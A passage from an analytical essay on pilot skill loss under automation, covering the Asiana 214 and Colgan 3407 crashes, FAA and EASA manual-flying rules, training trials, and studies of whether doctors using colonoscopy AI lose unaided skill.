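The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the trouble to the descent. A controller told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by that point they were well above the normal path. The flying pilot set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. Less than a minute later, to descend faster, he selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the target altitude. The aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.

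He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it stays on but no longer controls speed. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on both accidents, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily. With hold mode, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and stops controlling them. None of the three pilots noticed the mode change.

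At 500 feet, the aircraft was only slightly high, and its speed had just fallen to the target of 137 knots. But the engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the 700 it needed. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by that height, so the pilots should have gone around, but they continued and the speed kept falling. At about 200 feet they realised that they were low and slow, but they did not begin to go around until they were below 100 feet. According to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides by an NTSB investigator, the instructor said "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

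A small difference in switch positions would have kept the speed up. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this approach, at least one was always on. If both had been off at the same moment with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

### Handling, monitoring and a false belief

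The first failure was in handling: the flying pilot let the aircraft get too high, corrected clumsily, and stopped trimming below 170 knots. Trim relieves the pilot of the force needed to hold the nose in position, so a pilot who trims regularly is reminded through the control column that the aircraft is slowing. The NTSB investigator's slides describe him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills".

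The crew's failure to monitor airspeed turned a poor approach into a crash. At the descent rates in the NTSB's account, the aircraft took roughly 15 to 25 seconds to descend from 500 feet to 200, and nobody acted on the airspeed during that time. According to AOPA, the first officer called out "sink rate" more than once, but this was a warning about the descent rather than the airspeed. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

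That reliance rested on a mistaken belief. An NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said the flying pilot thought the automation would resume controlling speed after he had moved the levers, and would in any case keep the aircraft above a minimum safe speed. The autothrottle did have minimum-speed protection, but not in hold mode. Other Asiana pilots had similar gaps in their knowledge, which suggests the problem was their training rather than one pilot's memory. Casner and colleagues had suspected similar gaps among their 747 pilots.

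Asiana argued that the design was flawed and confusing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014), which noted that 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years. The NTSB put some of the blame on Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which it found had described the systems inadequately. It also found that a simpler design and better training could each make the error less likely.

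### Asiana's policy on manual flying

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. At a normal rate of descent, that left them less than a minute and a half of hand-flying before landing. The NTSB recommended that the airline encourage its pilots to start flying by hand earlier. In a statement in GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), Asiana said it had already carried out all four of the Board's training recommendations.

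The NTSB thought that with more opportunity to fly the 777 by hand during training, the flying pilot would "most likely" have trimmed better, noticed the falling speed and added power. This is plausible, since Ebbatson found that recent practice mattered most for speed control. But it is a judgment about what one man would have done. The Board listed the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches as a contributing factor, and did not include Asiana's automation policy there or in the probable cause.

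It is also doubtful that he had lost a skill. According to the NTSB investigator's slides, this was his first visual approach without a glideslope outside the simulator, and his simulator practice had been unlike what he faced. He was nervous about the approach beforehand. He may have been rusty, but the Board's summary gives no earlier measurement of his flying for comparison. The evidence is stronger that he had never properly learned how to fly this kind of approach or how the autothrottle worked, and that the crew stopped checking the speed because they thought automation was controlling it.

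More hand-flying would help with that last problem only if pilots also practised setting the thrust themselves. The Asiana pilot was moving the control column by hand when the speed dropped, but he had left the thrust to the automation, or thought he had.

### Colgan Air 3407: pulling back at the stall warning

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop flying from Newark crashed into a house near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes a mismatch between two of the crew's settings. Because of ice, the captain had turned on a switch that makes the stall warning go off at a speed about 15 knots higher than usual. But the first officer had not mentioned icing when she requested the landing speeds, so the crew planned to land at 118 knots instead of 138. The warning would therefore go off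 before the plane had slowed to the planned landing speed.

The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 2,300 feet. The aircraft was too fast for its position, so the captain cut the power almost to idle and called for the landing gear. The speed fell from about 180 knots to 131 in less than half a minute. To hold altitude as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose from 3 degrees to 9. Neither pilot reacted to the red and black bar marking the warning speed, which was visible on both their displays for 18 seconds.

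Then the stick shaker went off and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still about 20 knots above a stall. Within a second, the captain pulled the control column back with 37 pounds of force, which stalled the wing. He added power, but not full power. The Q400 has a stick pusher, which pushes the column forward if the wing stalls. It activated three times, and each time he pulled against it harder, with 41, 90 and then 160 pounds. The first officer retracted the flaps without being asked, which reduced the wings' lift. The aircraft hit the house less than half a minute after the warning began.

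### The captain's record

The captain was 47 and had 3,379 flying hours, 111 of them on the Q400. The NTSB compiled his history of tests and training.

| Year | Test or training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Instrument rating | Failed, then passed the same month |
| 2002 | Commercial licence, single-engine | Failed on takeoffs, landings, go-arounds and manoeuvres, then passed |
| 2004 | Commercial licence, multi-engine | Had to repeat the whole flight test, then passed |
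| 2004 | Simulator training at his first airline | Unsatisfactory twice at recovering from an approaching stall, later satisfactory |
| 2005 | First check at Colgan | Had to repeat one item |
| 2006 | Recurrent check | Failed on five items, then passed after retraining |
| 2007 | Airline transport licence and promotion to captain | Failed on a single-engine approach and landing, then passed |
| 2008 | Recurrent training, line check and move to the Q400 | Satisfactory |

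When the captain of Flight 3407 applied to Colgan, he disclosed only the first of his three failed licence tests. An instructor at his previous airline had noted "constant deviations up to full scale on glide slope", well outside the one-dot limit. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, and that Colgan had not identified and dealt with the weakness.

The Colgan captain had failed to acquire a skill, and the record of that failure begins before he flew for an airline. He had flown 56 hours in the previous 30 days, so lack of recent flying doesn't explain the crash. His last completed trip had six flights in two days, although he presumably shared the landings with his first officer.

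### What automation had to do with it

Automation played some part. The autopilot kept the aircraft level as its speed fell, so the pilots felt no change in the controls. It then disconnected just as the stall warning began, a combination Colgan's training had never included. The NTSB also noted that the captain had relied heavily on the autopilot to steady the aircraft, and thought this might have contributed.

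But the record suggests that he relied on the autopilot because he flew poorly, rather than the other way round. Ebbatson's results may have the same explanation, since weaker pilots may choose to fly by hand less.

Misplaced trust in a machine is also a poor explanation for why the pilots didn't notice the loss of speed. The captain had reduced the power himself, and both pilots knew from their training that they had to restore it by hand. The NTSB could not determine why the captain missed the warning signs. The first officer was busy with the landing gear, the radio and the flaps. The two pilots had also broken the rules by chatting about her career during the descent, but they had stopped about two minutes before the red and black bar appeared.

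Stall training probably had more effect on what happened next. Colgan's exercises covered only the first warning of a stall and, like Air France's, were predictable and aimed at losing little height. Under the written stall procedure at the captain's first airline, pilots were not to let the nose fall. Colgan did not consistently show Q400 pilots the stick pusher, and one of its check pilots estimated that about 75 percent of those who encountered it in the simulator tried to override it. If that estimate is right, the captain's attempt to override the pusher, which looks like his worst mistake, was the usual response of pilots who had not learned what the device was for. The crash led to changes in US law on pilot training.

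Even so, the training does not fully explain why the captain first pulled back on the control column. He had completed stall-warning exercises at Colgan several times with no recorded problems, and the NTSB judged that his reaction did not match that training and looked more like startle and confusion. After the accident, another Colgan captain made the same mistake with the icing switch on an approach to Burlington, Vermont. When the stick shaker went off, she pushed forward, added full power and recovered within seconds. However, she was already flying by hand and had probably heard about the Buffalo crash.

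In 1996 a crew testing a DC-8, a jet designed in the 1950s, stalled at 14,000 feet over Virginia, added power and failed to push the nose down. Like the Boeing 727 crew in 1974, they had little automation to blame for mishandling the stall. A pilot who pulls back in a stall may have forgotten what to do, but may also have learned it badly, been startled, or practised a different manoeuvre.

### What accident reports can establish

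Accident reports are more reliable on mechanisms than on motives. Flight recorders allowed the NTSB to measure how hard the Colgan captain pulled, and simulations showed that ice had barely affected the aircraft's performance. Investigators also rejected the theory that he was deliberately using a recovery technique for a different kind of stall, which he had seen in a training video. The Asiana pilots survived and could explain what they had believed, but the Colgan pilots died, so the NTSB could only list possible reasons why the first officer retracted the flaps.

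Like the accident files that the PARC/CAST group reviewed, these reports leave out successes, so they give no failure rates. Other 777 crews may have entered hold mode by accident and noticed in time, but nobody knows how many. An NTSB study of 37 major accidents involving crew error found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them, but it covered only accidents. The recovery at Burlington might have gone unrecorded if a check pilot on board had not told the captain that it would have to be reported.

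Investigators also know how the flight ended, which makes mistakes easier to find. Wings Magazine reported that investigators counted 20 to 30 errors on the Asiana approach, but it is hard to know how unusual that is without a similar count for ordinary approaches.

The Colgan captain's test failures were a less clear warning than they seem now, because failing is common. In 2008, 28.5 percent of applicants for a first commercial licence failed, as did 13.1 percent of those for a first airline transport licence. Using the closest 2008 rate for each of the captain's four failed licence tests, and treating the results as independent, the chance of failing all four is 0.103 × 0.285 × 0.094 × 0.131, or about 1 in 2,800. His record was probably not just bad luck. But the United States has tens of thousands of airline pilots, so others presumably have similar records and have never crashed. In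 2005, the FAA said that multiple test failures did not correlate with pilots' accident records. Even after the crash, first officers who had flown with the captain a month before it called him competent.

Deciding which factors to list as causes also takes judgment. The NTSB found that fatigue had probably impaired both Colgan pilots. The captain had spent the night before in an airport crew room, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle. The Board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, proposed listing fatigue as a contributing factor, but lost the vote 2 to 1 because the others thought its effect could not be established. Four years later, the Board listed fatigue as a contributing factor in the Asiana crash because it had "likely degraded" the crew's performance. A count of fatigue accidents based on these findings will therefore include the Asiana crash but not the Colgan one,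 and counts of handling errors depend on similar decisions.

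## Rules on manual flying practice and trials of training

Regulators in the United States and Europe have advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but they require little of it. US airline pilots must fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator every two years. Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires a set amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights.

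### What US law requires

The US recent-experience rule for airline pilots, *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars an airline from using a pilot who has made fewer than three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Pilots can make all of them in an approved simulator. A pilot who has made too few must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Flying's *Comparing Currency* describes it as routine for pilots to regain their landing qualification in the simulator.

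The airline rule does not specify how much of each flight the pilot must fly by hand. It also lacks a phrase used in the equivalent rule for charter flights, the eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

The US minimum of three landings in 90 days is also low. The long-haul first officers in the Munich tests averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90. That is more than twice the minimum, yet they flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Rice and Winter estimated that pilots fly by hand for three to six minutes per flight. At that rate, a pilot who makes only three flights in 90 days gets 9 to 18 minutes of practice.

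The training rules are more demanding. After the crash of Colgan Air 3407, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010. The act required the FAA to make airlines train pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and upsets, unsafe conditions that can lead to loss of control. The FAA issued these training requirements in November 2013 in a final rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (Federal Register, 2013). Airlines did not have to comply with them until 2019, ten years after the crash.

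The resulting regulation, in the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, requires every airline pilot to practise the following in an advanced simulator:

- flying slowly by hand
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings
- flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recovering from an upset
- recovering from a bounced landing
- recovering from a full stall and, on aircraft that have one, from activation of the stick pusher, with an instructor's guidance.

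Pilots must repeat the bounced landing exercise every 36 months and the other exercises on the list every 24 months. The list covers several training gaps that investigators found after the 2009 crashes, including full stalls and the stick pusher.

The FAA picked the manual manoeuvres "most critical to stall and upset prevention" for this training, according to its explanation quoted in SAFE's *GA Extended Envelope Training Required for Airlines*. It did not design the training to keep everyday hand-flying sharp. One hand-flown departure and arrival every two years may show pilots what they have forgotten, but it probably does little to preserve the skill, since Ebbatson found that steadier speed control was associated with practice in the past month. The rule also doesn't require any of the manoeuvres to be unexpected.

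### What the FAA advises

For ordinary flights, the FAA has issued only advice, starting with a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). The FAA reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. The alert contains no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was or whether automation had caused it.

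The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, "and potentially the entire flight". It also recommends that pilots practise with different combinations of equipment, such as the flight director off and the autothrottle on. This could help prevent the kind of autothrottle confusion that contributed to the Asiana crash.

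The FAA repeated this advice in slightly stronger form in its 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*. In 2017 it had encouraged hand-flying "when conditions permit" and flying whole flights by hand "if/when practicable and permissible". In 2022 it dropped both phrases but still expected captains to consider the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience before switching off the autopilot. The circular opens by stating that it does not have the force of law. The FAA still listed it as active in early 2026.

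Few airline pilots could fly a whole flight by hand, because airlines require the autopilot above 29,000 feet and most jets cruise higher than that. Flying a full departure or arrival by hand is more realistic, and it involves much more planning than flying only the last few hundred feet before landing.

Long-haul pilots also get fewer chances to land, because their crews often include extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and only one pilot can make each landing. The FAA advises airlines to make sure that these pilots regularly get time at the controls.

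The circular also criticizes how airlines test their pilots. Pilots know many of the compulsory hand-flown exercises well, such as an approach on one engine, so doing them well may reveal little about their general flying skill. The FAA suggests less familiar tests, such as a visual approach that starts 20 miles from the runway, with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from controllers. Testing only the final few miles, with the flaps and landing gear already set, mainly checks whether the pilot can move the controls accurately. A longer approach also tests whether the pilot can plan the descent, manage speed and height, and deal with a change of instructions.

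The FAA recommends continuing simulated failures until the aircraft has landed. In a runaway trim exercise, for example, an instructor might stop once the pilot has the aircraft under control. On a real flight, the pilot would still have to work through checklists, talk to controllers and land a damaged aircraft by hand.

### Europe's more cautious advice

In Europe, the main advice is EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin first issued in 2013 and revised on 23 June 2025. EASA encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. This advice is also not mandatory. EASA decided that the problem did not warrant a safety directive, which would have obliged airlines to act.

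EASA acknowledges that European airlines have very different policies on automation. Some require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. A pilot who changes airlines within Europe could therefore go from almost no hand-flying to a great deal under the same law.

The agency also distances itself from the FAA's circular, noting that the FAA suggests extensive hand-flying in normal operations. It says airlines should carefully assess the conditions in which pilots practise on commercial flights. It also advises airlines to use flight data monitoring to see how hand-flying affects the number and size of deviations, then adjust their policies. This would provide evidence that airlines badly need, but could also discourage pilots who already fear being flagged in the data.

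Whether EASA's caution is justified depends on how much risk practice adds and how much it helps in an emergency. In the invented figures used earlier to compare accident rates, maintaining pilots' skill prevented 0.2 accidents per million flights. If pilots practised on one flight in ten, the benefit would outweigh the risk as long as practice added fewer than two accidents per million practice flights. The real accident rate is about 1.3 per million flights, so on these figures practice would have to more than double a flight's accident risk before it did more harm than good. But if the benefit were smaller, a much smaller added risk could outweigh it, and nobody has measured the benefit or the added risk.

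Simulators avoid the risk to passengers and are the only sensible place to practise a stall in an airliner. Halldale reported a survey of airline managers by Sunjoo Advani, who argues that simulators are not enough because they are forgiving and lack real weather, traffic and fatigue. He said he asked a senior instructor to fly straight and level with the automation off and the flight-control computers in their most basic mode, and that the instructor "had a tough time doing it". Advani said this was not unique but did not report how many instructors he had tested.

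There is no sign of a stricter international rule. In September 2022, the United States described its draft circular to ICAO's assembly. The paper, ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), invites other countries to consider the circular but doesn't propose a requirement. The ICAO working group later found that many pilots rely too heavily on automation, but this finding doesn't bind airlines. EASA does not appear to have replaced its 2025 bulletin, and both US rules were in force in July 2026.

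### What auditors found at nine airlines

In 2016 the FAA did not know whether airlines had followed its advice. Members of Congress had asked the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General to examine how the FAA oversaw pilots' training in automation and hand-flying. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and interviewed managers, pilots and FAA inspectors.

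They found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand, and had not checked whether its 2013 alert had made any difference. Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to restrict hand-flying to "low-threat" environments. The wording resembled the FAA's advice to fly by hand when workload was low. But the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy effectively banned hand-flying.

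None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted official checks said most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Monitoring got even less attention, with only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioning it.

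Nine airlines are too few for a good estimate of how common these policies were. If two of nine discouraged hand-flying, the true share among all 81 airlines could plausibly have been anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The finding about the FAA doesn't depend on the sample, because it concerns whether the agency itself had a way of counting.

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for determining whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and said its 2013 training rule already covered this. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. They also wanted measures that airlines could use to evaluate pilots' monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but objected to basing training on such measures.

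In October 2020, the FAA announced plans to ask airlines what they had done about its 2017 alert. The Department of Transportation explained in a notice that a survey was the only reliable way to find out, because airlines do not publish their policies. According to the FAA's *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, the agency wanted the answers to help it write guidance for a time when pilots would have even fewer chances to practise. The results do not appear to have been published.

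### Whether to set a quota

Regulators could require a minimum amount of hand-flying rather than give advice that airlines can ignore. The FAA advises airlines not to set such minimums for their own pilots without evidence to support the number. In 2017 it asked for "scientific evidence", and in 2022 for "validated scientific evidence".

The case for a quota is that voluntary practice may not reach the pilots who need it. One manager commented in Advani's survey that less experienced pilots tend to practise hand-flying less than experienced ones. Pilots who doubt their ability have a reason to leave the autopilot on, especially if they worry about what the flight data will show.

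Airlines also have a financial reason to provide only the minimum training. Petitt (2018) points out in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft* that an airline that measures safety by the absence of accidents will have no data showing that it needs better training. An anonymous contributor to the pilots' forum thread *FAA SAFO Guidance to Manual flying proficiency* argued that when cost determines training, pilots get only what they need to pass, so regulators should require minimum times for hand-flying in training and checks.

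The main argument against a quota is that nobody knows how large it should be. Ebbatson did not identify a number of approaches above which pilots were good enough. The Munich tests compared pilots who made about three landings a month with pilots who made about 16, and did not cover the wide range in between.

Hours are also a poor unit for a manual flying quota. The FAA's example of a quota to avoid is ten hours of hand-flying a month. At three to six minutes of hand-flying per flight, a pilot would need 100 to 200 flights a month to reach it. Pilots could realistically comply only by hand-flying long stretches of level flight, which teaches them little.

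A quota could even make some flights more dangerous, because a pilot who was one approach short at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot when tired or in heavy traffic. The FAA prefers to let the captain decide case by case, and it advises just as firmly against blanket bans, such as never flying by hand at night. The managers in Advani's survey disagreed about whether some practice should be mandatory. Advani thought that making it mandatory did not always lead to a better solution.

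These objections are weaker against a quota that pilots could meet in a simulator, and regulators already enforce such a quota. The recent-experience rule requires three landings in 90 days regardless of how well the pilot flies. A similar rule could require a few raw-data approaches, which pilots could fly in the simulator without risk to passengers. The number would still be partly a guess, and simulator time is expensive. An airline could base the number on evidence by randomly assigning its pilots to fly one, three or six raw-data approaches a month and testing them all after a year.

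### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

More practice will not help much if pilots can use what they learn only in the situation they rehearsed. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether pilots have this problem in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that airlines must cover in regular training, including a stall, each in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as it might happen on a real flight.

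The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to emergencies in the familiar form, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. This is probably because a pilot who knows an emergency is coming only has to carry out the procedure. On a real flight, the pilot must first recognise what has happened and choose a response, and predictable exercises give little practice in either. The stall training at Air France and Colgan had the same weakness.

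The experiment suggests that a pass in a scheduled exercise is weak evidence of how a pilot would cope without warning. It doesn't show that rehearsal is useless, because it had no group of pilots who had never rehearsed the emergencies, and they might have done even worse. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the researchers recommended turning off the automation in training, so that pilots learn to identify abnormal situations without its alerts.

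Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable training works better. They divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, with a few changes to balance experience. The simulator had an airliner-style cockpit but behaved like a Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft that few of the pilots knew well.

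Both groups flew 14 short practice flights in about half an hour, each with either an engine failure or a rudder failure. Pilots in the predictable group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they practised each type of failure in one block. Pilots in the unpredictable group knew only that something would go wrong. The failures came in mixed order, on different sides of the aircraft and in different winds, and the pilots got an explanation after their first attempt at each pair of flights.

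The next test combined the two failures in a new way. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during takeoff, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft tends to turn and roll towards the weaker one. The pilot can hold it level with the remaining controls, but below about 80 knots too little air flows over them to overcome a large difference in power. The pilot therefore had to land fast or with little power, and could throttle back the good engine to reduce the imbalance.

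| Result | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with the throttles set to reduce the imbalance | 46% | 18% |

The difference in successful landings is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. A difference this large would arise in about one in 180 experiments if the two kinds of practice were equally good, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

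The advantage seems to have come from better understanding of the problem rather than better control of the aircraft. Every pilot flew a landing that tested manual skill before and after the practice, and the groups did not differ significantly either time. In the final test, pilots in the unpredictable group rated the events easier to understand and used the throttles more effectively, though they did not name the failures significantly faster.

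During practice, the unpredictable group had taken longer to identify the failures. An airline that judged training by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the other group's training, which left eight of ten pilots unable to land on the runway.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of surprise. Landman and colleagues also gave the pilots an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low, a fault neither group had practised. The unpredictable group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten pilots per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result fits the idea that varied practice teaches the principles behind a particular problem. If so, airlines still have to decide which problems to cover, and Bainbridge's worry still applies to faults nobody has thought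 of.

The trial can't show which part of the unpredictable training mattered most, because that group differed in what they knew beforehand, in the variety of the failures and in the order they met them. Landman and colleagues gave the final test soon after the practice and did not test the pilots again months later. They also tested pilots alone in a light aircraft, whereas an airline crew would have a second pilot, checklists and a heavier aircraft that responds differently.

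*Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), a study for EASA by the Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM, developed a simple technique for pilots to use when startled, and a session to teach it. The technique might have helped on Air France 447, where the trouble began in the first few seconds, but the pilots would still have needed to know what pitch to hold.

There is less research on how pilots can maintain their hand-flying skills over the years. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov proposes a programme that combines upset training with regular hand-flying in the simulator and on ordinary flights, and includes mathematical models of how skill fades. Airlines would still need to test whether such a programme works on pilots. Airbus announced in 2014 that pilots new to the A350 would begin training with a simulator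 session flown by hand, before they used the automation. This addresses how pilots first learn to fly the aircraft by hand, but not how they later lose the skill.

### Whether the rules have worked

No published study appears to show that the US training rule, the FAA's advice or EASA's bulletin has improved pilots' skill or reduced accidents. The training trials give some reason to expect that good simulator practice helps, but they tested particular exercises on small groups, not what airlines do to comply with the rules.

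Accident records are unlikely to show soon whether the 2013 rule works. Suppose that, without the rule, US airlines would have an average of one crash per decade of the kind it was meant to prevent. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be about an even chance of no such crash in its first seven years (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50). Other things also changed at the same time, including the simulators and the experience that airlines require of new pilots.

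Skill would be easier to measure than accidents, and researchers could do it by repeating Gillen's test of US airline pilots. He published his results in 2010, well before the new training became compulsory, so they provide a rough baseline. Higher scores today would be encouraging, although they could not show which change had produced them.

Researchers could also compare European airlines, which have different policies on manual flying. They could give the same unannounced raw-data approach to pilots from airlines that require full automation and pilots from airlines that encourage them to disconnect it. Several airlines of each kind would have to take part, because airlines also differ in other ways, such as whom they hire and how they train. Testing the same pilots before and after their airline changed its policy would be more convincing.

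## What has been measured among people who delegate work to AI

Aviation researchers turned the automation off and tested working pilots on tasks they had once mastered. Nobody appears to have tested programmers or machine-learning researchers this way after months of delegating work to AI. The closest match comes from medicine, where Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after they had started using it on some days. The best-known experiment on programmers tested how well they learn something new, and much of the other evidence is engineers' self-reports.

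*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) describes the field evidence that people who use AI become less capable without it as one contested observational study (the Polish one), "a template from aviation", and some small or correlational findings.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

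Four colonoscopy centres in Poland installed an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from about three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

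| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues resembles the pilot studies more than most software research does. The doctors had undoubtedly held the skill, they were doing their ordinary job, and the researchers counted what the doctors found without the AI. The researchers also had results from before the AI was introduced, which Gillen and the Munich researchers lacked for their pilots. The AI was more like a flight director than an autopilot, because it pointed things out while the doctor still did the procedure.

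### Reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill

The doctors got much busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find than other patients of the same age and sex.

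The results with the AI on give some support to these explanations. Even with its help, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but detection was lower than before whether the AI was on or off, as one would expect if the workload or the patients had changed. A real loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would also fit these results.

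Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose unaided detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain why rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest.

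A weaker objection is that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a doctor searching less carefully might still see them, and the doctors found only about six per 100 colonoscopies in either period.

Even if AI caused the drop, it probably didn't do so through skill decay. These doctors still did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the later period, about four fifths as many as before. A long-haul pilot who lands twice a month has lost far more practice than that. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

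Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor used to waiting for the machine to mark a growth may search less thoroughly when it is off. If so, the problem is closer to poor monitoring than to forgotten skill.

Unaided performance can fall without any loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension, some of them with an AI assistant. After 10 to 15 minutes, those who lost access to the assistant did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so reduced effort is a better explanation. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which people did better while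 using AI and showed no later loss of skill.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors cited *Flying the Needles* as evidence of a similar effect in pilots, but called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

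### After hospitals removed the AI

If the Polish doctors had lost skill, the loss should have outlasted the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a lasting effect at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

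| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

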